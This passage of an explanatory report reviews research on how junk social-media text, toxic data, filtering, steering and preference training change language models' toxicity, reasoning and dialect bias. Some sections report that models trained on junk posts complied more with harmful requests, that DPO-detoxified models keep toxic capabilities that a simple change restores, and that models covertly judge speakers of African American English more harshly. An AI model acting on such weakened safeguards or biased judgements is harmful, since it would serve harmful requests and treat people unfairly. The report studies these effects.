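Reasoning got worse with each increase in the share of junk. The psychopathy score fell at first and then rose sharply. It was even more erratic when junk was defined by content, dropping to 9.3 at 80% junk before reaching 46.1 at 100%. These swings probably reflect the instability of the questionnaire result more than the effect of the posts.

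Llama also accounts for almost all of the rise in psychopathy. After training on engagement junk alone, the three Qwen models scored 1.1, 2.1 and 12.2. The 4-billion-parameter model had scored 21.5 before the experiment, so its score fell sharply. The loss of reasoning was more consistent across models. All four did worse on ARC-Challenge with junk than with control posts, although the Qwen models lost 4 to 7 points and Llama lost 15. All four also complied more with harmful requests, but for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the difference from the control was barely a point.

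Results from four small models are weak evidence about a leading chatbot. Xing and colleagues also trained one larger model, Llama 3 70B, on junk, and its ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They compared it only with the base model, so some of that drop may come from the extra training itself rather than the junk.

The control set consisted of long posts that nobody liked, and hardly any real dataset looks like that. The revised paper adds two more realistic comparisons for Llama, one with randomly chosen posts and one with C4, a widely used collection of web text. The AdvBench risk rose from 61.4 to 83.1 after training on random posts and to 75.2 after C4. The rise from random posts was about four-fifths as large as the rise from junk, and the rise from C4 was half as large. A developer who added a scrape of Twitter to a model's training should expect something like the result for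 random posts. On ARC-Challenge, random posts and C4 did about equal damage, with scores of 66.8 and 66.6.

Abusive language is unlikely to explain much of this. A toxicity classifier gave the engagement junk an average score of 0.052 and the control posts 0.031, both very low. Length seems to matter more. When the researchers sorted posts by length alone, short posts led to an AdvBench risk 28.6 points higher than long ones. Sorting by popularity alone made a difference of only 6.4 points. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, lowering scores by 16.6 points compared with 10 for shortness. Most of the junk-trained model's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge contained no reasoning at all, as one might expect after training on a million tokens of short posts.

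None of these tests measured discrimination. A model can become more likely to explain how to commit a crime, or to choose callous answers on a questionnaire, without treating any group of people worse. The experiment shows that a modest amount of social-media text can weaken a model's safeguards, which might make hateful replies easier to get, but it doesn't show that the model learned the prejudices of the people who wrote the posts.

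Further training only partly reversed the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the Llama copy that had been trained on junk alone on either up to 50,000 instruction examples, or up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 followed by instruction tuning. Adding instruction tuning helped more than adding clean text. Even the best results remained 17.3 points short of the base model on ARC-Challenge, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. On ARC-Challenge, the model regained less than 3 of the 20 points it had lost. The researchers deliberately used general-purpose data, so they did not test whether repeating the original safety training would restore the refusals.

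### Training on the output of earlier models

Grok posts on X and trains on posts from X, so a later version may learn partly from what an earlier one wrote. In their feedback experiment with GPT-2, Taori and Hashimoto found no rise in toxicity, but they also counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the models picked words by random sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per text over 13 rounds. When they searched for the most likely continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Both cases used the same starting model and human-written data. Searching for the likeliest text exaggerated an existing tendency, and each new model learned from the exaggerated output.

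Taori and Hashimoto stopped this by training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. The count under the most-likely search then ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7, because a model that memorises its data also reproduces the proportions in it. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 32 to 599 on text the model hadn't seen.

In that experiment, people had written a fifth of each round's new examples. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) left these out in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. The model then generated a new set of biographies, which became the only training data for the next round. In one version, it completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so people had still written about half of the text. In the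 other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

The researchers measured bias by having the model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. Their gap score rises when the model identifies a profession more reliably for men than for women, or the reverse. They also compared training the same model repeatedly on its own output with starting each round from a copy that had never seen generated text.

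| Round | Same model, completions | Fresh copy, completions | Same model, whole biographies | Fresh copy, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on generated text consistently amplifies the bias, and more so when the same model keeps learning. The gap rose in all four cases in the first round, which supports the first claim. Later rounds were less consistent. With completions, the gap kept growing in the continuously trained model but mostly stayed near its first-round level with fresh copies. With whole biographies, the gap in the continuously trained model ended up almost back where it started, but this was hardly a recovery,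 because the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A different measure, based on the probability the model assigns to stereotyped statements, agrees better with their conclusion. With completions, it doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the continuously trained model but reached only 0.66 with fresh copies.

The model also became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so it was strengthening associations already in the human biographies. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continuously trained model with completions. This is weak evidence that training was going well, because the researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model's output is easy for its successor to predict. A developer who watched only perplexity would have missed both the growing gap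 and the falling exam score.

These results fit Taori and Hashimoto's bound, which guarantees a stable bias only if each model closely reproduces the proportions in its data and people keep adding new examples. The later rounds had no complete human examples, so the bound sets no limit on the bias. Theory on model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety in models that train on their own output, is consistent with this. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which the model's weights drift a little each round, and finds that a systematic error in the training procedure speeds up the collapse. It also cites earlier work in which regular additions of real data prevented collapse. Proskurina and colleagues did not try adding new human biographies in later rounds, so it is still unknown how much new human text would keep a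 language model's gender bias stable.

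## Filtering toxic text before training, and whose words it removes

Gehman and colleagues made GPT-2 either more or less toxic, depending on which pages they used to train it further. Removing toxic text from the corpus before pretraining can therefore make a chatbot somewhat less toxic, but the filters also remove harmless text, and more of it about some groups than others.

### How a filter works

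The simplest pretraining filter deletes every document that contains any word on a list. C4, the collection of web text that Xing and colleagues used as a comparison, was filtered this way with a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

The main alternative is a classifier, which gives each document a toxicity score. The developer picks a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also deletes more harmless text. Both methods can also filter individual sentences or passages. Deleting whole documents is simpler, but it may remove a long news report because of one quotation.

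Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found other approaches, such as blocking entire websites or keeping only text that resembles Wikipedia. Developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the filtering. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-2, did not mention filtering out harmful text.

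Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, is a well-documented recent example. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the procedure:

1. They took a dataset with toxicity labels in five categories: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias about disability, and violence and abuse. A text counted as toxic if it scored above zero in any category.
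2. They balanced the examples so that half were toxic, and trained a separate small classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish.
3. The classifiers scored the web documents in those languages.
4. The developers deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

The meaning of a Perspective score depends on how much toxic text was in Perspective's training examples. Apertus's developers avoided this problem by deleting a fixed share of text, which only required ranking the text correctly by toxicity. But they deleted the same share from languages with little toxic text as from languages with a lot.

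The 5% figure applies to only part of the corpus. Apertus's training data included 1,811 languages, but only nine had a toxicity filter. The developers also exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they considered already filtered. One of those collections supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens.

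### What filtering buys and what it costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effects of filtering by pretraining 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of two large corpora, C4 and the Pile. Some versions left out documents above a chosen Perspective score, and one left out documents containing a word on C4's list. An "inverse" version left out the least toxic documents.

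The researchers then measured how often each model produced toxic text. They also trained each one further to recognise toxic text and to answer questions on other subjects. The results for C4 are percentage changes from a model trained on the whole corpus:

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
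| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4 word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output. Perspective scored both the corpus and the output, which could exaggerate the benefit, but the word list doesn't use Perspective and still cut toxic output by a quarter. It removed 21% of the data, though, while a Perspective threshold of 0.7 achieved about the same benefit by removing 14%. Even the strictest filter left a good deal of toxicity, lowering the rate of toxic output on non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from 41.8% to 19.8%.

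Filtering mostly made models only slightly worse at recognising toxicity, and some of the difference may be noise. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, and the two sets differ by 1.9 points on one test. But every filter in their table that removed toxic text made recognition worse, and the strictest one lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 75.6% on a test of hate speech written to fool classifiers. Some researchers take such results as a reason to keep toxic text in the corpus and correct the model afterwards.

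The drop in question-answering performance is harder to interpret because filtering also leaves less text to train on, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge may explain the drop. Yet answers improved when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data, so it also matters which text is removed. In the Pile, books contained the most profanity and sexual content, but they were also among the most useful sources for answering questions.

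Filtering for quality can't replace filtering for toxicity, because it can make a model's output more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues removed C4 documents that looked unlike Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites, models trained on the rest answered questions better but produced 7% to 11% more toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a likely reason when they built a similar filter, which favoured pages like those that Reddit users link to. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the remaining text was more toxic on average.

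### Working on tokens instead of documents

A document can be mostly harmless and still contain a few toxic words, so some researchers now work on individual tokens. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted for slightly more. They first scored each training example by its influence on toxic output, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by only 10% at most, and deleting half reduced it by a third but made perplexity 21% worse.

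Their improved method, IF-Guide, scores every token and subtracts its influence on harmless output, so that common words like "the" don't rank highly. It then leaves the selected tokens in the data, at most 2% of the total, and penalises the model for predicting them. Ordinary pretraining minimises the sum of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. IF-Guide reverses the sign for the selected tokens:

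loss = −Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

Training lowers this loss by making ordinary tokens more likely and the selected tokens less likely. Filtering only stops a model from learning from a passage, whereas this objective trains the model not to write it.

The researchers compared the methods on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, trained from scratch on a billion tokens. The toxicity columns show how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. One classifier mainly detects open abuse, and the other targets implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes.

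| Method | Open toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Classifier filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

The two ordinary filters did not worsen perplexity here. Coalson and colleagues replaced the deleted text with clean text, so every model trained on the same amount. This fits the suspicion that some of the losses in the 2023 experiments came from having less data. But they measured perplexity only on text that wasn't toxic, so the result doesn't fully test how much filtering harms a model.

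IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more, but the first column overstates the reduction. The researchers chose its toxic examples from RealToxicityPrompts, which also supplied the test prompts, and used the same classifier to choose the examples and grade the output. With the other classifier, the rate fell by a little more than half. IF-Guide also made the models less fluent, raising perplexity by amounts ranging from 4% for the smallest model to 29% for a Llama model with a billion weights. The researchers attribute this to the small training set and expect the method to scale well, but they had no larger pretraining run to support that. Using IF-Guide in further training of an existing model looks more practical, since it reduced the rate of open toxicity by a factor of roughly four to eight and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

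Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied plain removal to individual tokens. They tested it on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked medical tokens in the corpus. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced them in the input.

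For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than removing documents. This advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The same probably won't hold for toxicity. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with hidden tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one. They think it succeeded by telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this explanation, their filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic language consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so a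 model filtered for toxicity could not rely on unfamiliar tokens in the same way.

Token-level filtering could remove a slur from a news report and leave the rest, but it can't correct a classifier that mistakes a harmless word for abuse.

### Whose words go

Hate-speech classifiers make that mistake more often with African American English, as Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the word list used to filter C4 also removed non-pornographic text about gay people and other minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that detoxified language models handled minority dialects worse.

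Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the share of mentions of named people that filters remove. They sampled English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and matched the names to a database with people's gender and origin. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The classifier that filtered Dolma, another public corpus, removed less than 1% of mentions for every group, but again more for women than for men.

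These gaps could arise even if the filters judged every sentence correctly. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer may want to exclude pornography, and if women appear in it more often than men, an accurate filter will remove more mentions of women. Whether or not the filter made mistakes, the model will learn from a corpus with relatively fewer mentions of women.

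The choice of filter greatly affects which text is removed. C4's list matched mostly sexual words, while a list from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, matched words about race such as "slave" and "blacks". Two classifiers that supposedly detect the same thing also disagreed. Only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, a tool that the Pile's creators used.

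### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of who is affected. It tests four pretraining filters on 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl: the C4 and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tests three guardrails, which are models that check for harmful text while a chatbot is in use: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge.

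The researchers looked for sentences that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a named person whose gender and birthplace they could look up. They then calculated how many of each group's sentences each system flagged:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
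| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

In Stranisci and colleagues' tests, C4's word list and the guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often, but the other three filters showed little difference or flagged transgender people slightly less. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. The guardrails also tended to agree with C4's list more than with the other filters, so text on certain subjects may be removed from both the training data and the chatbot's conversations.

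The rates are so high because, according to the paper, the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They are not rates for the web at large, where C4's list removed only a few per cent of mentions in the earlier study. Selecting sentences this way can also make the list appear to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose the list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 20 about cisgender people but only 6 about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate will be 20 out of 40 (50%) for cisgender people and 20 out of 26 (77%) for transgender people.

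The published numbers don't entirely match this description of the sample, either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to 100% or more. For cisgender people they add up to 77.3%, so more than a fifth of that group's sentences triggered none of them. The researchers had also collected 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. Rates across both sets would show much better how unequally the filters treat the groups.

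### What people would have kept

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and one student objected that removing it would lose useful health information.

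These percentages don't mean that nine out of ten deletions in a real corpus are mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful cases. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic. The guardrails were also at a disadvantage because they received isolated web sentences as if a user had typed them.

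The students themselves agreed on 85% of the sentences, which sounds better than it is. Both kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their score was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Advertisements for sex work were especially difficult. The students gave the objectification of sex workers as one reason to remove such text and sex workers' visibility as one reason to keep it. A larger and more varied group might well make different decisions about what to remove.

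Of the 257,210 sentences the filters did not flag, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or harmful in how they represented people. Stranisci and colleagues count these as failures of the filters. But the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged, so a guardrail's classification is weak evidence that a filter should have removed a sentence.

### Which words flag Central Americans?

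In the strangest result, C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America. Almost all of these sentences must have contained at least one listed word, but Stranisci and colleagues don't report which words. A tiny sample probably doesn't explain the result, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the same sentences, which would be impossible with fewer than about 400.

Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but Dolma's classifier, which was trained on abusive comments, flagged only 8.1%. The sentences therefore probably contain sexual vocabulary and few insults. In the earlier study, the five most common matches for C4's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The United Nations' definition of Central America includes Mexico, and pornographic sites often use nationalities as category labels. A few such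 sites repeating the same labels across many pages could produce a rate this extreme.

Anyone with the data could easily check this by counting which listed word triggered each flag and how many websites the sentences came from. They could then remove duplicates and recalculate the rate with one word at a time taken off the list. If a few pornographic sites account for most of the flags, a developer could block those sites and keep ordinary writing about Central America. If "sex" triggers the flags across many unrelated sites, the list is probably also deleting health advice and news, and the developer should drop the word or require further evidence that a page is pornographic.

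## Correcting a model that has learned from toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of a corpus also removes harmless text and tends to make models worse at recognising abuse. A developer could instead leave the toxic text in, or even add some, and correct the model after pretraining. An experiment with posts from the forum 4chan suggests that this can work better than starting with clean text, at least in small models. But studies of how models judge speakers of African American English have found that correction can make a model polite while leaving its judgements unfair.

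### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. Every copy got the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and the researchers added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none to 25%. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. Because the amount of C4 never changed, no model did worse merely because it had a smaller amount of clean text, a problem that had complicated earlier filtering experiments.

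As the share of 4chan text in the training data grew, the models got steadily better at recognising toxic text, and a moderate share also raised their MMLU scores. But the models wrote more toxic text as well. The researchers gave them 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, whose toxic examples target 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people, and used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The model trained without 4chan text scored 41.4, and the one trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5.

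### Why more toxic text might help

While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving the activations one way makes the output more toxic and moving them the other way makes it less so. But a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, and the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept *i* by comparing its direction *v* with that of every other concept and taking the closest match:

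entanglement(*i*) = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Correcting toxicity also affects harmless concepts that overlap with it. With an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units along the toxicity direction also moves them 8 units along the harmless concept's direction. With an overlap of 0.4, they move only 4 units along it.

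The researchers suspected that rare concepts overlap the most, and they tested this on a tiny model with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns. The geometry of this setup means the largest overlap can't be below 0.43, and the well-represented patterns averaged about 0.8. Patterns with few training examples overlapped more, but their overlap fell towards the average as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is a rare concept in C4, adding 4chan posts might give it a direction that overlaps less with those of other concepts.

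Researchers trained probes on Olmo, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each of Olmo's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. That difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for correcting a model.

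The probes give the proposed mechanism only modest support. An accurate probe means that toxic and harmless texts are easy to separate, but the model's concept of toxicity could still overlap with other concepts. The probes also came from the 25% model, but the 10% model was easier to steer. If a clearer concept of toxicity were all that mattered, the 25% model should have been at least as easy to steer.

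### Steering and preference training

The researchers' main method of correction was inference-time intervention, a form of steering. It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is writing. In outline, software takes the output *h* of each of 30 chosen attention heads and replaces it with

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

where *v* is the direction of toxicity and α is the strength of the push. They tried three strengths.

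They also tried prompting for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on instructions with good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

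| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
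| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score by 5 points in the clean model and by 33 points in the 10% model, while the loss rose by 0.03 in both. DPO lowered the score by less than 3 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the 10% model. After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model scored less than 2 points better than the clean model, although it had started 8 points worse.

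Strong steering almost eliminated the 10% model's toxicity on ToxiGen, but it made the model much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, rose from just under 14 to about 25, compared with 18 for the clean model under the same setting. A fairer comparison uses settings with a similar loss. The 10% model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering, and showed much lower toxicity on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8). But the clean model did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 against 14.3).

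The advantage under steering therefore depends a good deal on the test, possibly because the probes were trained on ToxiGen sentences. If the steering directions came from those probes, they would suit ToxiGen's prompts particularly well. DPO doesn't use probes, and the 10% model also did better on both tests after DPO, with an even larger lead on RealToxicityPrompts. This makes the choice of test a less convincing explanation for the advantage, and is probably the best evidence that the effect is real.

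Li and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that keeps every document but marks each with its toxicity score, so that a user can ask for text with a score of zero. One version of the earlier method scored 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. Another scored 19.0 and 30.1, with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering beat both versions on all three measures.

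### Should developers add toxic text?

Adding more 4chan data did not always reduce toxicity further. Above 10%, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%, at 26.9, and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues picked the 10% model because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, a choice that makes its results look slightly better than they should. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment. That share could be quite different for a leading chatbot. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts may overlap less to begin with, and adding toxic text may then help less.

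Perspective scored all the output, so the results also depend on a single classifier's criteria for toxicity. The models trained with 4chan data also had more training text in total. Training a model with the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show whether the benefit came from the toxicity or from the additional informal conversation.

Developers usually have a large web crawl and must decide how much of its most toxic text to delete. Few face a choice between C4 and C4 plus 4chan, and even C4, which had already been through a word filter, was only relatively clean. The experiment is good evidence that some very toxic text need not ruin a model that will get further training, but it is weaker evidence about where to set a filter.

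The answer also depends on who controls the finished model. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out, and without steering the 10% model is more toxic than the clean one. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can make sure steering is always on, but a developer who publishes the weights can't.

DPO changes the weights themselves, but its effects aren't necessarily permanent. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic and then examined how it had changed internally. The model still had the toxic capabilities it had learned in pretraining and had only learned to bypass them. With a simple change, the researchers could bring the toxic behaviour back. They studied one small model from 2019, but the finding may help explain why even harmless fine-tuning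 can break a chatbot's safety training. Li and colleagues saw it as a reason to give a model a clear concept of toxicity from the start, since post-training wouldn't erase the concept.

Much larger models have a related problem. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measurement of toxicity, but it comes from the team at Anthropic that studies the inner workings of Claude, one of the most capable models. It suggests that developers should test a corrected model in situations the correction didn't cover.

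### Prejudice without offensive words

A toxicity score is of little use for detecting whether a model judges people by their dialect, because the model's language can be perfectly polite even when it recommends a worse job for someone based on how they speak.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers instead gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams had "they be feelin too real" where its standard version had "they feel too real". They put each tweet into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of next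 words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

For tweets with the same meaning, the association of a word with AAE is

*q*(word) = average of log [ *p*(word after the AAE tweet) / *p*(word after the standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after the standard version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the dialect makes the word more likely. The researchers used 2,019 such pairs. They also used tweets that differed in content, as they would in real life, and the results were similar.

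Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the words it associated most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only the tweets, the top words for speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". They call the first kind of stereotype overt and the second covert. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933.

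The models also tended to match AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. The occupations they linked most strongly to AAE included cook, soldier and guard, and those they linked least included psychologist, professor and economist. The association with AAE accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. Singers, musicians and comedians were also strongly linked to AAE, which fits another old stereotype.

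In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of African American English (AAE) speakers of an unspecified crime, compared with 62.1% of standard English speakers. When asked to choose between life in prison and death for first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English speakers. These figures can't be used to predict what would happen in a court, where there would be real evidence. But a tweet about bad dreams has no bearing on a murder, so any consistent difference between the two groups is a sign of bias.

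Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against departures from standard English could adequately explain the results. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, such as "finna" for the immediate future, and each one evoked the stereotypes.

### What human feedback changed

To find out whether post-training helps, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the favourability of each model's top five words on a scale from −2 to 2:

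| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, while the change in the covert ones was small enough to be chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. That is a strong way to put it, since the gap widened because the overt stereotypes got better, without the covert ones getting measurably worse. They attribute the difference to people generally recognising and removing open racism, both when they filter data and when they rate answers, but rarely noticing the covert kind.

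GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways other than human feedback, so a controlled experiment is more informative. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a single base model, Llama 3 8B, with DPO and two other preference methods, using Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Overt associations changed more than covert ones, whose overall pattern stayed much the same under all three methods. After DPO, for example, the covert association scores of personality traits rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly all the scores rose by a similar amount, so the differences between traits barely changed.

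Barnhart and colleagues confirmed that preference training does little to change covert attitudes, but not that these attitudes are always negative. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that Llama 3 associated African American English (AAE) with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. They did find the link between AAE and less prestigious jobs in almost every model when the tweets also differed in content.

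The researchers also tried preference data in African American English (AAE), which they made by having GPT-3.5 translate the original dataset. The general pattern also held with this data. However, machine-translated AAE may be a poor substitute for real AAE, which is rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets are in AAE. It also cites research finding that reward models, which score answers during post-training in place of human raters, were about 4% less accurate on AAE text and often scored standard English higher. If these findings are right, post-training can add to the bias that a developer wants it to remove.

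### Newer models

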